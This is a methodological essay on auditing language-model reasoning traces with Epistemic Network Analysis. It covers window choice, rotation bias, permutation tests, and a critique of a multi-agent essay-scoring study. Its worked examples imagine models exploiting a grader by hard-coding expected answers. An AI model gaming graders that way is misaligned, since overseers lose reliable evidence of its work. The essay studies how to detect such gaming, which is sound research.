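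An auditor who combines many traces into one network for a whole model must also choose between averaging and summing them. Tan, Swiecki and colleagues, in *Epistemic Network Analysis and Ordered Network Analysis in Learning Analytics*, normalize each unit first and then average, so every unit has equal weight. *MENA* (2025), which extends ENA to emotions in nursing practice, sums the raw counts of everyone in a condition to draw that condition's network. If one model produced trace A and also a trace with ten times the counts of trace B, averaging would give the G–V and P–V connections equal strength, while summing would make P–V ten times as strong as G–V. Averaging seems the safer default for reasoning traces because their lengths vary enormously, and a few very long traces could otherwise determine the combined network.

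Normalization fails for traces with no connections because it divides zero by zero. In Shaffer and colleagues' analysis of *Hamlet* and *Romeo and Juliet*, 21 of the 71 characters never connected any of the five codes. The standard calculation put all of them at one spot on the *Romeo and Juliet* side of the map, nearer to death than to love, although they had no connections to justify that position. The paper proposes placing empty networks at the centre instead. An auditor whose codebook focuses on graders and shortcuts should expect many empty networks, because plenty of honest traces will mention neither. The number of empty networks is itself worth reporting.

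### Projecting the vectors onto a map

With six pairs of codes, each trace is a point in a six-dimensional space, and with a dozen codes it is a point in 66 dimensions. To draw the points on a page, ENA rotates the space and keeps two directions:

p = R(v* − m)

Here m is the average of all the normalized vectors, R is a matrix whose two rows are the chosen directions, and p is the trace's position on the map. Subtracting m puts the average trace at the origin.

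Researchers usually choose the directions in one of two ways. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread. It knows nothing about groups. Means rotation starts from two groups that the researcher names, such as traces from before and after training, and takes as its first axis the line between their averages:

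r = (m₁ − m₂) / |m₁ − m₂|

To get the second axis, ENA removes from every vector the part that lies along r and applies SVD to what remains.

If traces A and B each form a group of one, the first axis is (0, 2, −3, −2, 3, 0)/√26, with entries in the order of the table above. Trace A scores +.58 on this axis and trace B scores −.58. SVD gives the same axis here because two points vary only along the line between them.

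With hundreds of traces, the two methods can give very different maps. If most of the variation comes from the subject of the problem, such as geometry or algebra, the first SVD axis will tend to follow the subject, and a real but smaller difference between two models may not show. *Multiclass Rotations in Epistemic Network Analysis* (Knowles, Barany and colleagues, 2023) compared SVD with a version of means rotation that handles more than two groups, using data from engineering students at five universities. SVD captured 28 percent of the variance and the rotation only 12 percent, but the rotation separated the universities far better, scoring 70 on a standard test statistic for group differences, compared with 8 for SVD. SVD is therefore the better choice for studying how traces vary in general, and means rotation for studying how two models differ. However, an axis chosen to separate two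 groups will separate even random groups to some extent.

Either way, the map shows only part of the variation in the data. In *MENA*, the plot showed the first two axes, which accounted for 63 percent of the variance among participants.

### Placing the codes

So far the map has a point for each trace but no codes. To make the map readable, ENA places the codes on it as nodes, so that a trace lies towards the codes that its connections involve. The weight of a node in a trace's network is the sum of the connections attached to it. The network's centroid is the weighted average of the node positions:

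c = Σ wₖxₖ / Σ wₖ

where wₖ is the weight of node k and xₖ is its position. ENA then searches for the node positions that make Σ (p − c)², summed over all the units, as small as possible. In other words, it tries to bring every network's centroid close to that network's point. The same positions serve every network in the analysis.

The worked example shows that this step can mislead. From the connection counts, the node weights are:

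| | P | G | S | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trace B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The two networks differ a great deal, but their node weights are nearly the same, so ENA has to place G far to the right of P to separate the two centroids. Trace A then appears on the grader's side of the map, even though special-casing is next to the grader in trace B, not trace A. The weights differ only because trace A starts with P and trace B starts with G, and the first segment of a trace has only one neighbour.

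Two traces can have the same centroid even when they have no connections in common. Suppose a section break in the middle of each trace stops the fourth segment from connecting to the fifth. (ENA users can set such boundaries, and connections never cross them.) Trace A now has only P–S and G–V connections, three of each, and trace B has only G–S and P–V. Their similarity is 0, but every node has a weight of 3 in both networks, so the centroids coincide wherever the nodes are placed. Shaffer and Ruis acknowledge in their worked example that very different networks can have the same centroid, because no two-dimensional summary can keep everything.

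ENA software checks for this by correlating the positions of the points with the positions of the centroids along each axis. Shaffer and colleagues recommend a correlation of at least .9, which many analyses easily reach. *How YouTube Frames ChatGPT Use in Education* (2026), a study of 52 videos, reports .96 and .97. The Shakespeare analysis originally had .88 on one axis and .75 on the other, which rose to .93 and .94 once the empty networks were moved to the centre. The check would not help with traces A and B in their original form, because two points always fit a line perfectly. A high correlation means that the node positions are a fair guide to where the points lie, but a reader may still guess wrongly which connections put them there.

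The remedy is to look at the connections themselves, and the easiest way to do this is to subtract one network from the other. Because both have the same six pairs, the subtraction is entry by entry. Normalized trace A minus normalized trace B gives:

| P–G | P–S | P–V | G–S | G–V | S–V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +.46 | −.69 | −.46 | +.69 | 0 |

ENA draws positive differences in one colour and negative ones in another, with thicker lines for larger differences. An auditor would see that special-casing is tied to problem analysis and verification to the grader in trace A, while the pairings are reversed in trace B. It is best to print the numbers as well, because a thick line in a subtracted plot may represent a small difference. Tan and colleagues, for example, multiply the differences by five in their tutorial to make the lines legible.

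### How much depends on the window

All these results used a window of two. With an unlimited window, each segment connects to every code that appeared earlier in the trace. Trace A then has 3 P–S connections, 3 G–V connections and 2 of every other kind. Trace B has 3 G–S connections, 3 P–V connections and 2 of every other kind. The similarity is 32/34, or about .94, so two traces that looked quite different now look nearly the same.

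The change isn't gradual:

| Segments in the window | Similarity of traces A and B |
|---|---|
| 2 | .32 |
| 3 | .38 |
| 4 | .80 |
| 5 | .84 |
| 6 or more | .94 |

The similarity jumps at a window of four because the window then reaches far enough back from the second half of each trace to pick up connections typical of the other trace. For example, trace A gains a P–V connection and a second G–S connection. If the auditor instead treated each trace as one block and marked each pair as present or absent, as ENA did before it had a moving window, all six pairs would be present in both traces and the similarity would be exactly 1.

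With a wide window, ENA mostly shows which codes occur in a trace, and a simple count already shows that. ENA adds something only if the window is short compared with the passages the auditor wants to distinguish. But a short window will miss real connections between distant segments. If a model decides in its tenth sentence to hard-code the answers and does so in its two-hundredth, a window of five won't link the two.

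### Choosing a window from the data

Siebert-Evenstone and colleagues compared a wide and a narrow window on chats from a team of five engineering students over eleven activities in RescuShell. The wide window connected every message in an activity to every other, while the narrow one connected each message only to the three before it. They chose three because their reading of the chats suggested that most explicit connections fell within that span. With the wide window, talk about collaboration appeared to be closely tied to the design work. But when they plotted when each code occurred during one activity, they found that the students had talked about collaboration only at its start and end. The narrow window weakened these connections and strengthened the ones among the technical codes.

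Reasoning traces are prone to the same artefact, since many begin by restating the task and end with an answer. With an unlimited window, the code "restates the task" would connect to every code that follows it.

But the study can't show that the shorter window is correct. It covers only one team, and its judgement that the collaboration links were spurious depends on a theory about conversation. The paper acknowledges that connecting the whole activity is appropriate if the opening frames everything that follows. This could reasonably apply to a trace whose first paragraph lays out a plan.

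In *A Method for Determining the Extent of Recent Temporal Context*, Ruis, Siebert-Evenstone and colleagues offer a more systematic way to choose the window. They drew 200 messages at random from 54,896 that students had sent in Nephrotex, another engineering simulation. For each message, two raters independently marked the earlier messages it referred to. The window a message needs is the number of messages from it back to the earliest one marked, counting both.

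The researchers used kappa to measure how well the raters agreed on which messages needed a window of each length. Kappa was at least .84 for every length up to nine, and Shaffer's rho indicated that agreement would have stayed above .65 if the raters had rated the whole dataset. About a quarter of the messages referred to nothing earlier, and another quarter referred only to the message just before. A window of seven was the shortest that captured all the relevant references for more than 95 percent of the messages, and no message needed a window longer than 18.

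As a test, they built ENA models for 48 students with every window size from 1 to 13. The separation between novices and more experienced students was fairly robust to window size. The map stopped changing significantly at a window of seven, which matched the raters' result.

This is a good procedure, and an auditor could copy it by having two readers mark the earliest sentence that each of 200 random sentences relies on. There are three reasons to be careful with the result.

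One problem with the 95 percent rule is that it only penalises windows for being too short. Half of the Nephrotex messages needed a window of two or less, so a window of seven gave each of them at least five irrelevant neighbours. That may be tolerable when connections are common, but less so when the auditor is interested in a rare code, because a few chance connections can outnumber the real ones.

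References in a trace may also reach much further back than those in a chat. A model can return to an equation from 300 sentences earlier. If 5 percent of sentences depend on distant material, the rule permits the auditor to ignore those sentences, and one of them might contain a decision to exploit the grader. It would be sensible to read the sentences with the longest references before dropping them.

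Window size is measured in segments, not words, which can distort comparisons between models. If one model writes sentences of ten words and another writes sentences of 25, a window of five sentences covers 50 words of the first model's text and 125 of the second's. The second model may then show more connections just because of its punctuation. An auditor should repeat the sampling for each model. If the results differ much, it may be better to cut both models' traces into pieces of similar length.

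### How recent studies choose

In practice, researchers often choose a window with less effort than this. *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025), on group discussions that included AI participants, used a window of four utterances, following a published guideline. *Self-regulated Learning Processes in Secondary Education* (2024), which analysed logs of learners' activity, used 50 lines. Khatri and colleagues used an unlimited window for their debates between language-model agents, because the agents often challenged or elaborated on claims from much earlier in the debate. That reason is principled, and plausible for a debate as short as an essay-level one. The drawback, as in the worked example, is that the network moves closer to a record of which codes occurred.

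These window sizes aren't always comparable, either. Siebert-Evenstone and colleagues' window of three excludes the current message, whereas Tan and colleagues' window of seven includes the current line and the six before it. *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* describes its window both as four utterances and as looking four turns back, which could mean four or five in total. An auditor should state the total number of segments, including the current one, because changing the window from three segments to four in the worked example changed the similarity from .38 to .80.

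Li and colleagues did better by choosing a window of four turns in advance, to represent a short episode of questioning, and then repeating the analysis with windows of three, five and six. Highly rated and low-rated consultations still differed on the main axis in every week. This is weak evidence alone, since means rotation is designed to find such a difference each time. More convincingly, the full pattern of differences between the two groups' connections barely changed. Its average correlations with the original were .970, .980 and .952.

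Li and colleagues' result was stable and the worked example's was not, partly because traces A and B are contrived so that everything depends on what is next to what. Real dialogues are messier, and Li and colleagues compared averages of about 100 dialogues per group, which hide changes in individual networks, as the Budapest interviews showed. They also tested a fairly narrow range of window sizes, so their check doesn't show what would have happened with a window of two or with no limit.

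An auditor could reasonably use a sample of marked references to set the main window before comparing the models, and then report results for much smaller and much larger windows too. Setting it afterward would let the auditor try ten windows and report only the one with the clearest difference, leaving out the other nine tests.

### What the counts leave out

The pairs have no direction, so the counts don't record order. If trace A were reversed, so that the model began by verifying against the grader and ended by analysing the problem, the connection vector for a window of two would be the same. This is fine for some purposes, but an auditor may care a great deal whether the model looked at the grader before or after it wrote the special case.

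For example, in the second week of Li and colleagues' data, ENA showed a stronger connection between routine questions and facilitative talk (such as greetings and reassurance) in highly rated consultations. But when the researchers estimated how likely each move was to follow another, a routine question was slightly more likely to lead straight to facilitative talk in the low-rated consultations, by 1.8 percentage points. Both results can be true because ENA counted both orders within four turns, while the other analysis counted only the very next move. Even so, inferring the sequence from the ENA plot would have given the wrong answer. Directed networks, which a later section covers, keep the order of moves.

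Negation disappears too, unless the codebook separates adopting a shortcut from rejecting it.

Quotation may be the more awkward problem for reasoning traces, because models often restate their instructions. Suppose a prompt includes a warning not to hard-code the values the grader expects. A model that repeats the warning will produce a G–S connection, or several if it repeats the warning four times. If only one set of traces came from prompts with the warning, the comparison could show a strong difference in the G–S connection, which is the one the auditor is interested in, even if the models solved the task in the same way.

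The auditor can prevent this during coding by giving quoted ideas their own codes or leaving quoted passages uncoded. Rereading the text also helps. Shaffer and Ruis describe a feature of the ENA software that lists the utterances behind any line in a network and colours them by which of the two codes they contain. In trace B, the G–S line comes from the first four segments. By reading those four sentences, the auditor could tell whether the model was copying the grader's answers or explaining why it would not.

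## Testing whether two networks differ, with a study of model debates

Two batches of traces never have exactly the same average network, even if one model wrote both. An auditor who subtracts one network from the other will therefore always see some lines, and has to work out whether they reflect a real difference or chance in which traces landed in each batch. ENA users often decide this with a significance test on the first axis of the map. If means rotation has chosen that axis to separate the groups, the test gives far too many false positives. This problem affects the study that comes closest to using ENA on model reasoning.

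### Five agents score an essay

Khatri and colleagues built a system in which five copies of one language model, Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, debate what score a school essay deserves. Their roles come from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of argument. One agent claims a score, another gives grounds for it, and a third supplies the warrant, the reason those grounds support that score. A rebuttal agent then agrees or argues for a higher or lower score, and a judge decides. Each agent speaks once, after reading the essay, the scoring rubric and everything the earlier agents wrote.

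The essays came from a public collection of writing by American secondary students, and trained raters had scored each one from 1 to 6. The researchers took twelve essays at each score, 72 in all. They called a debate accurate if the judge's score exactly matched the human one, so a miss of one point counted the same as a miss of four.

Two researchers coded all 360 turns with a published scheme for conversational argument, marking each code as present or absent. Ten of its codes occurred in the debates, including assertion, elaboration, agreement, objection, challenge, response, proposition and justification. A proposition is a statement that calls for discussion or action, such as leaning towards a different score. A justification appeals to a norm or rule, such as the rubric. The coders worked independently and then resolved their disagreements by discussion, but the paper doesn't report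 how often they disagreed. ENA then produced one network per debate, with an unlimited window.

With the original prompts, 20 of the 72 debates (27.78 percent) were accurate, while giving every essay the same score would have been right for 12. On a means-rotated map, the accurate debates averaged −0.21 on the first axis and the inaccurate ones 0.08. The effect size d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, was 1.19. A t-test gave p < .001, where p is the probability of a gap at least this large if the groups do not differ.

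Accurate debates had stronger connections among justification, agreement, elaboration and assertion, while inaccurate debates had stronger connections among proposition, challenge and response. Khatri and colleagues interpret this to mean that models in the accurate debates tied their scores to the rubric, whereas models in the inaccurate debates argued over scores without consistently tying them to it.

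The researchers revised the prompts accordingly. The warrant agent now had to name a rubric criterion before judging whether the essay met it, and the grounds and warrant agents could no longer propose new scores. The model, the rubric and the sampling settings stayed the same. When the system rescored the same 72 essays, it got 29 (40.28 percent) exactly right. The researchers coded the new debates and placed them on the original map, where accurate and inaccurate debates no longer separated (d = 0.01). They conclude that ENA can be used to diagnose a fault in a system's reasoning, guide a repair, and check whether the repair changed the reasoning as intended.

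Such a tool would be very useful to an auditor, but the evidence for each step is weaker than these figures suggest, starting with the evidence for a difference between accurate and inaccurate debates.

### Why the usual test is too easy to pass

Khatri and colleagues followed standard practice in running a t-test on a means-rotated axis. Tan and colleagues do the same in their tutorial, with data from the RescuShell students, and get a p-value of about .00000005 on that axis and exactly 1 on the second.

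Means rotation produces that 1 regardless of the students. It puts the whole difference between the two group averages on the first axis, so a test on the second can't find any. A test on the first axis finds a difference too easily, because means rotation puts even accidental differences between the averages there.

A stricter significance threshold does not necessarily solve this. *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates*, which also used means rotation, divided the usual threshold of .05 by three to allow for multiple comparisons. This corrects for the number of tests, but not for choosing an axis that favours a positive result in each one.

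Biologists ran into the same problem when they compared the shapes of bones. Their method, between-group principal components analysis, draws its axes through the group averages. With two groups there is only one axis, the same one that means rotation uses. Cardini, O'Higgins and Rohlf (2019), in *Seeing distinct groups where there are none*, explain that the axes capture all the variation between the group averages but only a fraction of the variation within each group, so the groups look tighter and further apart than they are. In an extreme example, Bookstein (2019), in *Pathologies of Between-Groups Principal Components Analysis in Geometric Morphometrics*, generated 300 random measurements for each of 30 imaginary specimens and arbitrarily divided the specimens into three groups of ten. The plot showed three completely separate clusters, and so did all twelve repetitions.

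ENA datasets usually have fewer variables than that, but the test can fail even with very few. In *Cross-validated Between Group PCA Scatterplots*, Cardini and Polly (2020) simulated three groups of 40 cases with no real difference between them and tested for a difference on the fitted axes. A sound test at the .05 level gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. This one did so in 25 to 30 percent of simulations with only four variables, and in almost all of them with 60 or more. The same test on all the original variables had a false-alarm rate of about 5 percent. Cardini and Polly ran the faulty version only to measure the distortion, and they call testing on such axes circular.

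### How large a gap can chance produce?

The size of the effect is easy to estimate. Suppose both groups of traces come from the same source, and their connection vectors vary in k independent directions, with a standard deviation of σ in each. In any one direction, the difference between the averages of n₁ and n₂ traces has a variance of σ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). The squared distance between the averages is the sum of the squared differences in all k directions, so its expected value is

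kσ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

If the auditor had chosen an axis in advance, only one of the k terms would appear on it. Means rotation draws its axis through both averages, so the whole distance appears. The spread of the traces along that axis is still about σ. Dividing the distance by the spread gives the d to expect from noise alone:

d ≈ √(k(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

The value of k is usually lower than the number of connections, because many connections rise and fall together. Cardini and colleagues make the same point about bone measurements, which are correlated and so behave like a smaller number of independent ones. A common way to estimate the effective number of dimensions is to square each axis's share of the total variance, add up the squares and divide 1 by the result. Tan and colleagues report these shares for RescuShell, starting with 32, 24 and 15 percent. These shares give a k of about 5 for 15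 connections.

With 26 novices and 22 experienced students, noise alone would then produce a d of about 0.65, but the observed d was 1.88. Even if all 15 connections varied independently, the formula gives 1.12, and a value as high as 1.88 would be very unlikely. So the difference between the RescuShell groups is probably real, even though the tutorial's p-value is far too small.

The debates are harder to judge. Ten codes give 45 possible connections, three times as many as in RescuShell, which suggests a higher k. But the unlimited window ties many connections together, which lowers it. Khatri and colleagues do not report the variance shares, so the table shows the result for three plausible values, with 20 accurate and 52 inaccurate debates:

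| Effective dimensions (k) | d expected from noise | Chance that noise gives d of 1.19 or more | d left after removing the expected noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.3% | 1.03 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 4% | 0.85 |
| 20 | 1.18 | 45% | 0.18 |

The last column subtracts the squares because the squares of distances from independent sources add up. All the figures assume normally distributed data with equal variation in each of the k directions. Real connection vectors are less regular, so the figures are only a guide.

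The table leaves open whether the difference between accurate and inaccurate debates is real. If k is about 5, the difference is almost certainly real, though a little smaller than it looks. If k is about 20, randomly labelling 20 of the debates "accurate" would often produce as large a gap. The published p-value of less than .001 does not distinguish between these cases, but the researchers could use their data to find out which one holds in a few minutes.

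Collecting more traces helps with part of the problem. *An Exploration of Pathologies of Multilevel Principal Components Analysis*, a simulation study of a related method, found that spurious differences shrank considerably as the groups grew. The formula gives the same result, since with 1,000 traces from each of two models and a k of 20, noise would produce a d of only 0.2.

However, that difference would still be significant in an ordinary t-test. The t statistic is d divided by √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), so if d comes from noise alone, t is about √k, whatever the number of traces. When k is 20, t is about 4.5 and p is below .0001. Even when k is 5, the test gives a false positive more than half the time. An auditor who compared two large batches from the same model would usually get a tiny difference with a very small p-value.

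### Shuffling the labels

One remedy is to measure how large a gap the method produces when the labels are random. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2013) describe a general version of this test in *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests*. The auditor finds the axis that separates the groups and measures the gap along it, then shuffles the group labels, finds a new axis for the shuffled groups, and measures the gap again. After a thousand shuffles, the p-value is approximately the share of shuffled gaps that are at least as large as the real one.

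To demonstrate the test, Wei and colleagues drew two samples of 50 cases from the same distribution in 1,000 dimensions. An axis fitted to the original labels separated the samples very well, but axes fitted to shuffled labels did equally well, so the test correctly found no evidence of a difference.

The test must fit a new axis after every shuffle. Cardini and Polly's faulty test also shuffled labels, but it kept the axes fitted to the original labels. Because those axes were designed to separate the real groups, the real groups nearly always looked further apart than the shuffled ones.

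In means rotation, the axis runs through both averages, so the gap along it is the distance between the two average connection vectors. The auditor can compute that distance, shuffle the labels and compute it again, without drawing a map. The free R package *diproperm* (2020) runs the general version of the test.

Wei and colleagues also warn against replacing the plain distance with a t statistic, because it divides by the spread and can therefore respond to a difference in spread. In one of their examples, two groups had the same average but different distributions. The test using the t statistic correctly detected the difference in distribution, and the test using the plain distance correctly detected no difference in average.

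An auditor could easily meet this situation, because training might make a model's traces more uniform without changing the average network. The spread also shrank in the debate study, where the standard deviation on the first axis fell from about 0.24 with the original prompts to 0.08 with the revised ones. If the auditor wants to know whether the average changed, the plain distance is the better choice. Groups of equal size also help, because Wei and colleagues prove that their test of averages is exact under unequal spreads only when the groups are equally large and normally distributed. An auditor who can generate more traces can easily make the groups equal, but Khatri and colleagues couldn't choose how many debates would be accurate.

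Shuffling also has to match how the auditor collected the traces. Suppose two models each make 100 attempts at each of the same ten problems. Attempts at one problem resemble each other, so the auditor can't treat them as 1,000 independent traces per model. It is safer to average each model's networks for each problem, then randomly swap the two models' averages within problems. Ten problems allow only 1,024 combinations of swaps. More attempts would make each average more precise, but the auditor would need more problems to tell whether the difference holds for problems in general.

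The debates need a similar precaution. Khatri and colleagues don't break down accuracy by essay score. If the system was right more often about middling essays than about very good or bad ones, the agents may have talked differently in accurate and inaccurate debates because the essays differed, even if their way of arguing had no effect on accuracy. Shuffling the labels only among essays with the same human score would rule out this explanation.

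A shuffled-label test of the whole network doesn't show which connections differ. *Comparing network structures on three aspects* presents a permutation test for networks of psychological variables that compares individual connections as well as overall structure. In simulations, its false-alarm rate was close to the intended level. Those networks are calculated differently from ENA networks, but an auditor could test each ENA connection in the same way, by shuffling the labels. With 45 connections, about two would pass a .05 threshold by chance, so the auditor would have to correct for the number of tests.

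### Testing on new traces

The other remedy is to choose the axis with some of the traces and test it on the rest. Once the axis is fixed, accidental differences in the new traces are as likely to point one way as the other, so an ordinary t-test works again. The software already supports this, and Tan and colleagues show how to build a map from the experienced students alone and then place the novices on it. For a fair test, an auditor would instead split each group's traces between a half that builds the map and a half that tests it. All the traces about a given problem should go in the same half. Otherwise, the result will partly reflect how well the axis fits those particular problems.

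With 20 accurate debates, splitting the data would leave only ten for the test. An alternative is to leave out one trace at a time, fit the axis to all the others and use the missing trace's position on that axis as its score. Cardini and Polly found that plots of such scores hardly separated groups that did not differ, but a significance test on the scores still had a false-alarm rate of 15 to 25 percent. The scores are not independent, because any two of the axes share almost all their data. An auditor who uses this approach should still shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure after each shuffle.

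An auditor can have a model write a thousand new reasoning traces overnight, whereas a classroom researcher can't easily find another 48 students who have done the same internship. The auditor can therefore choose the codebook, the window and the axis using one batch, then test them on a batch generated afterward. This also guards against the bias from trying several windows and keeping the best one. Shuffling the labels guards against that bias only if every shuffle repeats the search.

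The debate study could have done this by running the original prompts on 72 more essays and placing the resulting debates on the original map. If the accurate debates had again fallen on the left, that would have been strong evidence of a real difference.

The second round is not such a test, because Khatri and colleagues changed the prompts at the same time as they collected new debates. They placed the new debates on an axis they had fitted to the first round, and the accurate and inaccurate debates did not separate. They take this as a sign that the new prompts removed the difference, which they may have. But the difference would also have disappeared if it had been noise in the first round.

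### Did the new prompts work?

The number of essays scored correctly rose from 20 to 29. The revised system corrected 17 scores that had been wrong, but got 8 wrong that had been right. Both versions scored 12 of the other 47 essays correctly and 35 incorrectly.

Khatri and colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only the essays whose result changed. If the new prompts made no difference, each of the 25 changes would be equally likely to go either way. The test statistic is (17 − 8)²/25 = 3.24, which gives a one-tailed p of .036. But this version of the test relies on an approximation that is rough for only 25 cases. The exact one-tailed p is .054, the chance of getting 17 or more heads in 25 tosses of a fair coin. A two-sided test, which would also count a large fall in accuracy as evidence of a difference, gives about .11.

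The difference between .036 and .054 is unimportant, since both values suggest that the new prompts probably helped and neither is strong evidence. The researchers also tested the new prompts on the same essays that had led them to revise the prompts, and new essays would have been a fairer test. Because the model's output is partly random, it would help to know how many results change when the system runs twice with the same prompts. If 20 of the 72 results changed on a repeat run, 25 changes after the revision would look less remarkable.

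It is much clearer that the new prompts changed what the agents wrote. Turns with a justification rose from 52 to 225 out of 360, while objections fell from 57 to 12 and responses from 43 to 5. On the map, the average debate moved from about 0 to −0.42, a shift of nearly twice the standard deviation in the first round. This shift doesn't depend on how the researchers divided the debates into accurate and inaccurate.

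However, the prompts instructed the agents to connect their evidence to the rubric, and the coders counted appeals to the rubric as justification. So the shift shows that the model complied, but not that it applied the rubric more carefully when scoring the essays.

The positions on the map give a reason to doubt that it did. Accurate debates averaged −0.21 in the first round. In the second, accurate and inaccurate debates both averaged −0.42, well past the first-round average for accurate debates. Yet 43 of the 72 scores were still wrong, an accuracy of 40 percent. If the first round's relationship between position and accuracy had continued in a straight line, accuracy would have been about 60 percent, by a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads. The relationship may level off, or noise may have exaggerated it in the first round. But the shortfall is also what one would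 expect if easy essays had led to both talk about the rubric and accurate scores, without the talk causing the accuracy.

Khatri and colleagues raise this possibility, writing that the convergence "could also reflect prompts making all debates sound uniformly rubric-grounded", whether or not the score was correct. This seems at least as likely as their preferred explanation. They had chosen a smaller gap between accurate and inaccurate debates as the main sign of success, but a prompt that made every agent recite the same paragraph would close that gap completely, and the network could then no longer help anyone tell which scores to trust.

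This shows a risk of using the same network both to repair a system and to check it. Before the revision, connections to justification may have helped identify debates that reached the wrong score. Afterwards they did not, because nearly every debate had them. An auditor would need another sign of bad reasoning, preferably one that the new prompts do not mention.

The study lacked two controls that would help show why accuracy rose. It had no single-agent baseline, so it is unclear whether one agent with the revised instructions would have scored the essays as well as five. It also had no ablation, a test that removes one change at a time to see which ones mattered. Banning two agents from proposing new scores might have caused most of the improvement. The paper acknowledges both gaps.

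Another useful test would compare the ENA-based revision with one from somebody who had read a dozen bad debates but never seen a network. An experienced teacher might advise "Refer to the rubric" without seeing a network. Khatri and colleagues say that they did not choose the revision by intuition, and the diagnosis probably did guide them, but the study doesn't show that they needed ENA.

### Would counting the codes have been enough?

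Users of ENA argue for analyzing the connections between ideas rather than counting how often each idea appears. Khatri and colleagues draw on earlier work by Swiecki and colleagues, who argued that frequency-based methods treat each contribution to a discussion as an isolated event, even though people respond to one another.

Counts can miss such links, as they did with the invented traces A and B, but that doesn't show that two groups of real debates differ in the same way. Khatri and colleagues say that accurate and inaccurate debates overlapped substantially in which codes appeared but differed sharply in how the codes connected. This is the right claim to make for ENA, but the paper doesn't support it with code counts for each group. Even if the groups shared most of their codes, the counts could still separate them.

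With short debates and an unlimited window, counts and connections are hard to pull apart. Here is an invented debate of five turns:

| Turn | Codes |
|---|---|
| Claim | assertion |
| Grounds | elaboration |
| Warrant | justification, agreement |
| Rebuttal | agreement |
| Judge | assertion |

With an unlimited window, the network has 12 connection counts. Five involve justification, although that code appears only once. If the warrant agent had left out the justification, or the coders had missed it, all five would disappear. A thick line to justification may therefore only mean that the code is common. One coding error can also change a large part of a network, which makes it more important to know how well the coders agreed.

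*How YouTube Frames ChatGPT Use in Education* sorted 52 videos into three groups by their most frequent codes, then used ENA to compare the groups. The code for presenting ChatGPT as a tutor applied to 64.5 percent of the passages in one group and 2.3 percent in another. ENA showed large differences between the groups, which was almost inevitable because a code that rarely appears can't have many connections. Choosing the axes by SVD avoided the bias of means rotation, but the differences were already present in the counts used to define the groups. ENA may still have given a useful description of the videos, but the large differences are not evidence that analyzing connections revealed anything new.

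A frequency-only baseline would show whether the connections separate the groups better than code counts alone in a particular dataset. For each trace, the auditor counts how often each code appears and normalizes the counts in the same way as the connections. Ten codes give ten counts per trace, compared with 45 connections. The auditor then fits one axis to the counts and another to the connections, using the same half of the traces, and compares how well they separate the groups in the other half. Testing on new traces is essential here too, because the 45 connections have more opportunities to fit noise and would tend to look better on the traces used to fit the axes.

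The comparison is more informative if the auditor also fits an axis to the counts and connections together. If adding the connections does not improve the separation between the groups, the auditor can use the counts alone, which are simpler and do not require a choice of window. If the separation improves, the auditor has evidence that the groups differ in how ideas are arranged in the traces, and not just in how often each idea appears. This comparison would require no new coding of the debate transcripts.

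## Methods that keep order, outcome or finer structure

Even if connections separate two sets of traces better than code counts do, undirected connections may not keep enough information for an audit. An ENA network shows that checking and answering occur near each other, but not which came first, whether the answer was right, or whether the check had anything to do with the answer. Several other methods keep some of this information but need more labels or more data.

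### Recording which code comes first

Ordered network analysis (ONA) is a directed version of ENA from the same research group. It treats each segment as a response to the segments just before it. In the simplest version, the strength of the connection from code i to code j is

d(i → j) = Σ y(t, i)·x(t, j)

summed over all segments t. As in ENA, x marks a code in the current segment and y a code earlier in the window. A code can also follow itself, so n codes give n² connections. A dozen codes give 144, compared with 66 in ENA.

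Transition network analysis looks only at the very next step. It counts how often code j comes immediately after code i, written n(i → j), and divides by the number of times that anything comes after i:

p(i → j) = n(i → j) / Σₖ n(i → k)

Suppose a trace has 20 transitions from Verify, of which 12 lead to another Verify, 5 to Plan and 3 to Answer. The transition probabilities are .60, .25 and .15.

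Here are two invented traces of three segments each. In the first, the model carries out a calculation, verifies it and then answers. In the second, it calculates, answers and then verifies. With a window of three, ENA gives both traces one connection between each pair of codes, so their networks are identical. The directed counts differ:

| Trace | Implement → Verify | Implement → Answer | Verify → Answer | Answer → Verify |
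|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implement, Verify, Answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Implement, Answer, Verify | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Transition network analysis separates them more clearly. In the first trace, Implement leads to Verify and Verify leads to Answer, each with a probability of 1. In the second, Implement leads to Answer and Answer leads to Verify, so the traces have no transitions in common. The order matters to an auditor because a check made before the answer can still change it, while many checks made afterward only restate it.

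The two directed methods have different weaknesses. If a model writes "Hmm" (Monitor) between a calculation (Implement) and a check (Verify), transition network analysis records the steps from Implement to Monitor and from Monitor to Verify, but no link from Implement to Verify. ONA's window would still capture that link, but choosing the window is still difficult.

Transition probabilities can also make weak evidence look strong. If a model mentions the grader once and then special-cases an input, that transition has a probability of 1. If another model mentions the grader 50 times and special-cases an input after 40 of those mentions, the probability is only 0.8, but the evidence of a habit is much stronger. An auditor should report the counts beside the probabilities.

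Tan and colleagues describe an earlier ONA study of military teams learning to assess threats on radar. The study found significant differences, missed by unordered models, between teams trained under different conditions. This shows that order can matter in human teamwork, but it is weaker evidence about reasoning traces. ONA's extra connections also give means rotation more directions in which to find accidental differences. An auditor who finds a difference with ONA but not with ENA should therefore check it by shuffling the labels or testing new traces.

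### Which transitions go with correct answers?

*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* provides some evidence on transitions in model reasoning, using a framework called ThinkARM. The dataset contains 410,991 sentences from 15 models that each solved the same 100 olympiad-level problems. Some companies hide their models' traces, so for those models the researchers could code only the visible answers.

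They first asked which short sequences of codes distinguish reasoning models from ordinary ones. For each sequence, they calculated how much its presence or absence in a response revealed about which kind of model wrote the response. The most informative sequence was Explore followed by Monitor, as when a model writes "Maybe we can try..." and then "But wait, hold on." Monitor followed by Explore came second. They conclude that the two kinds of model differ in how they structure their reasoning, not just in how much they write.

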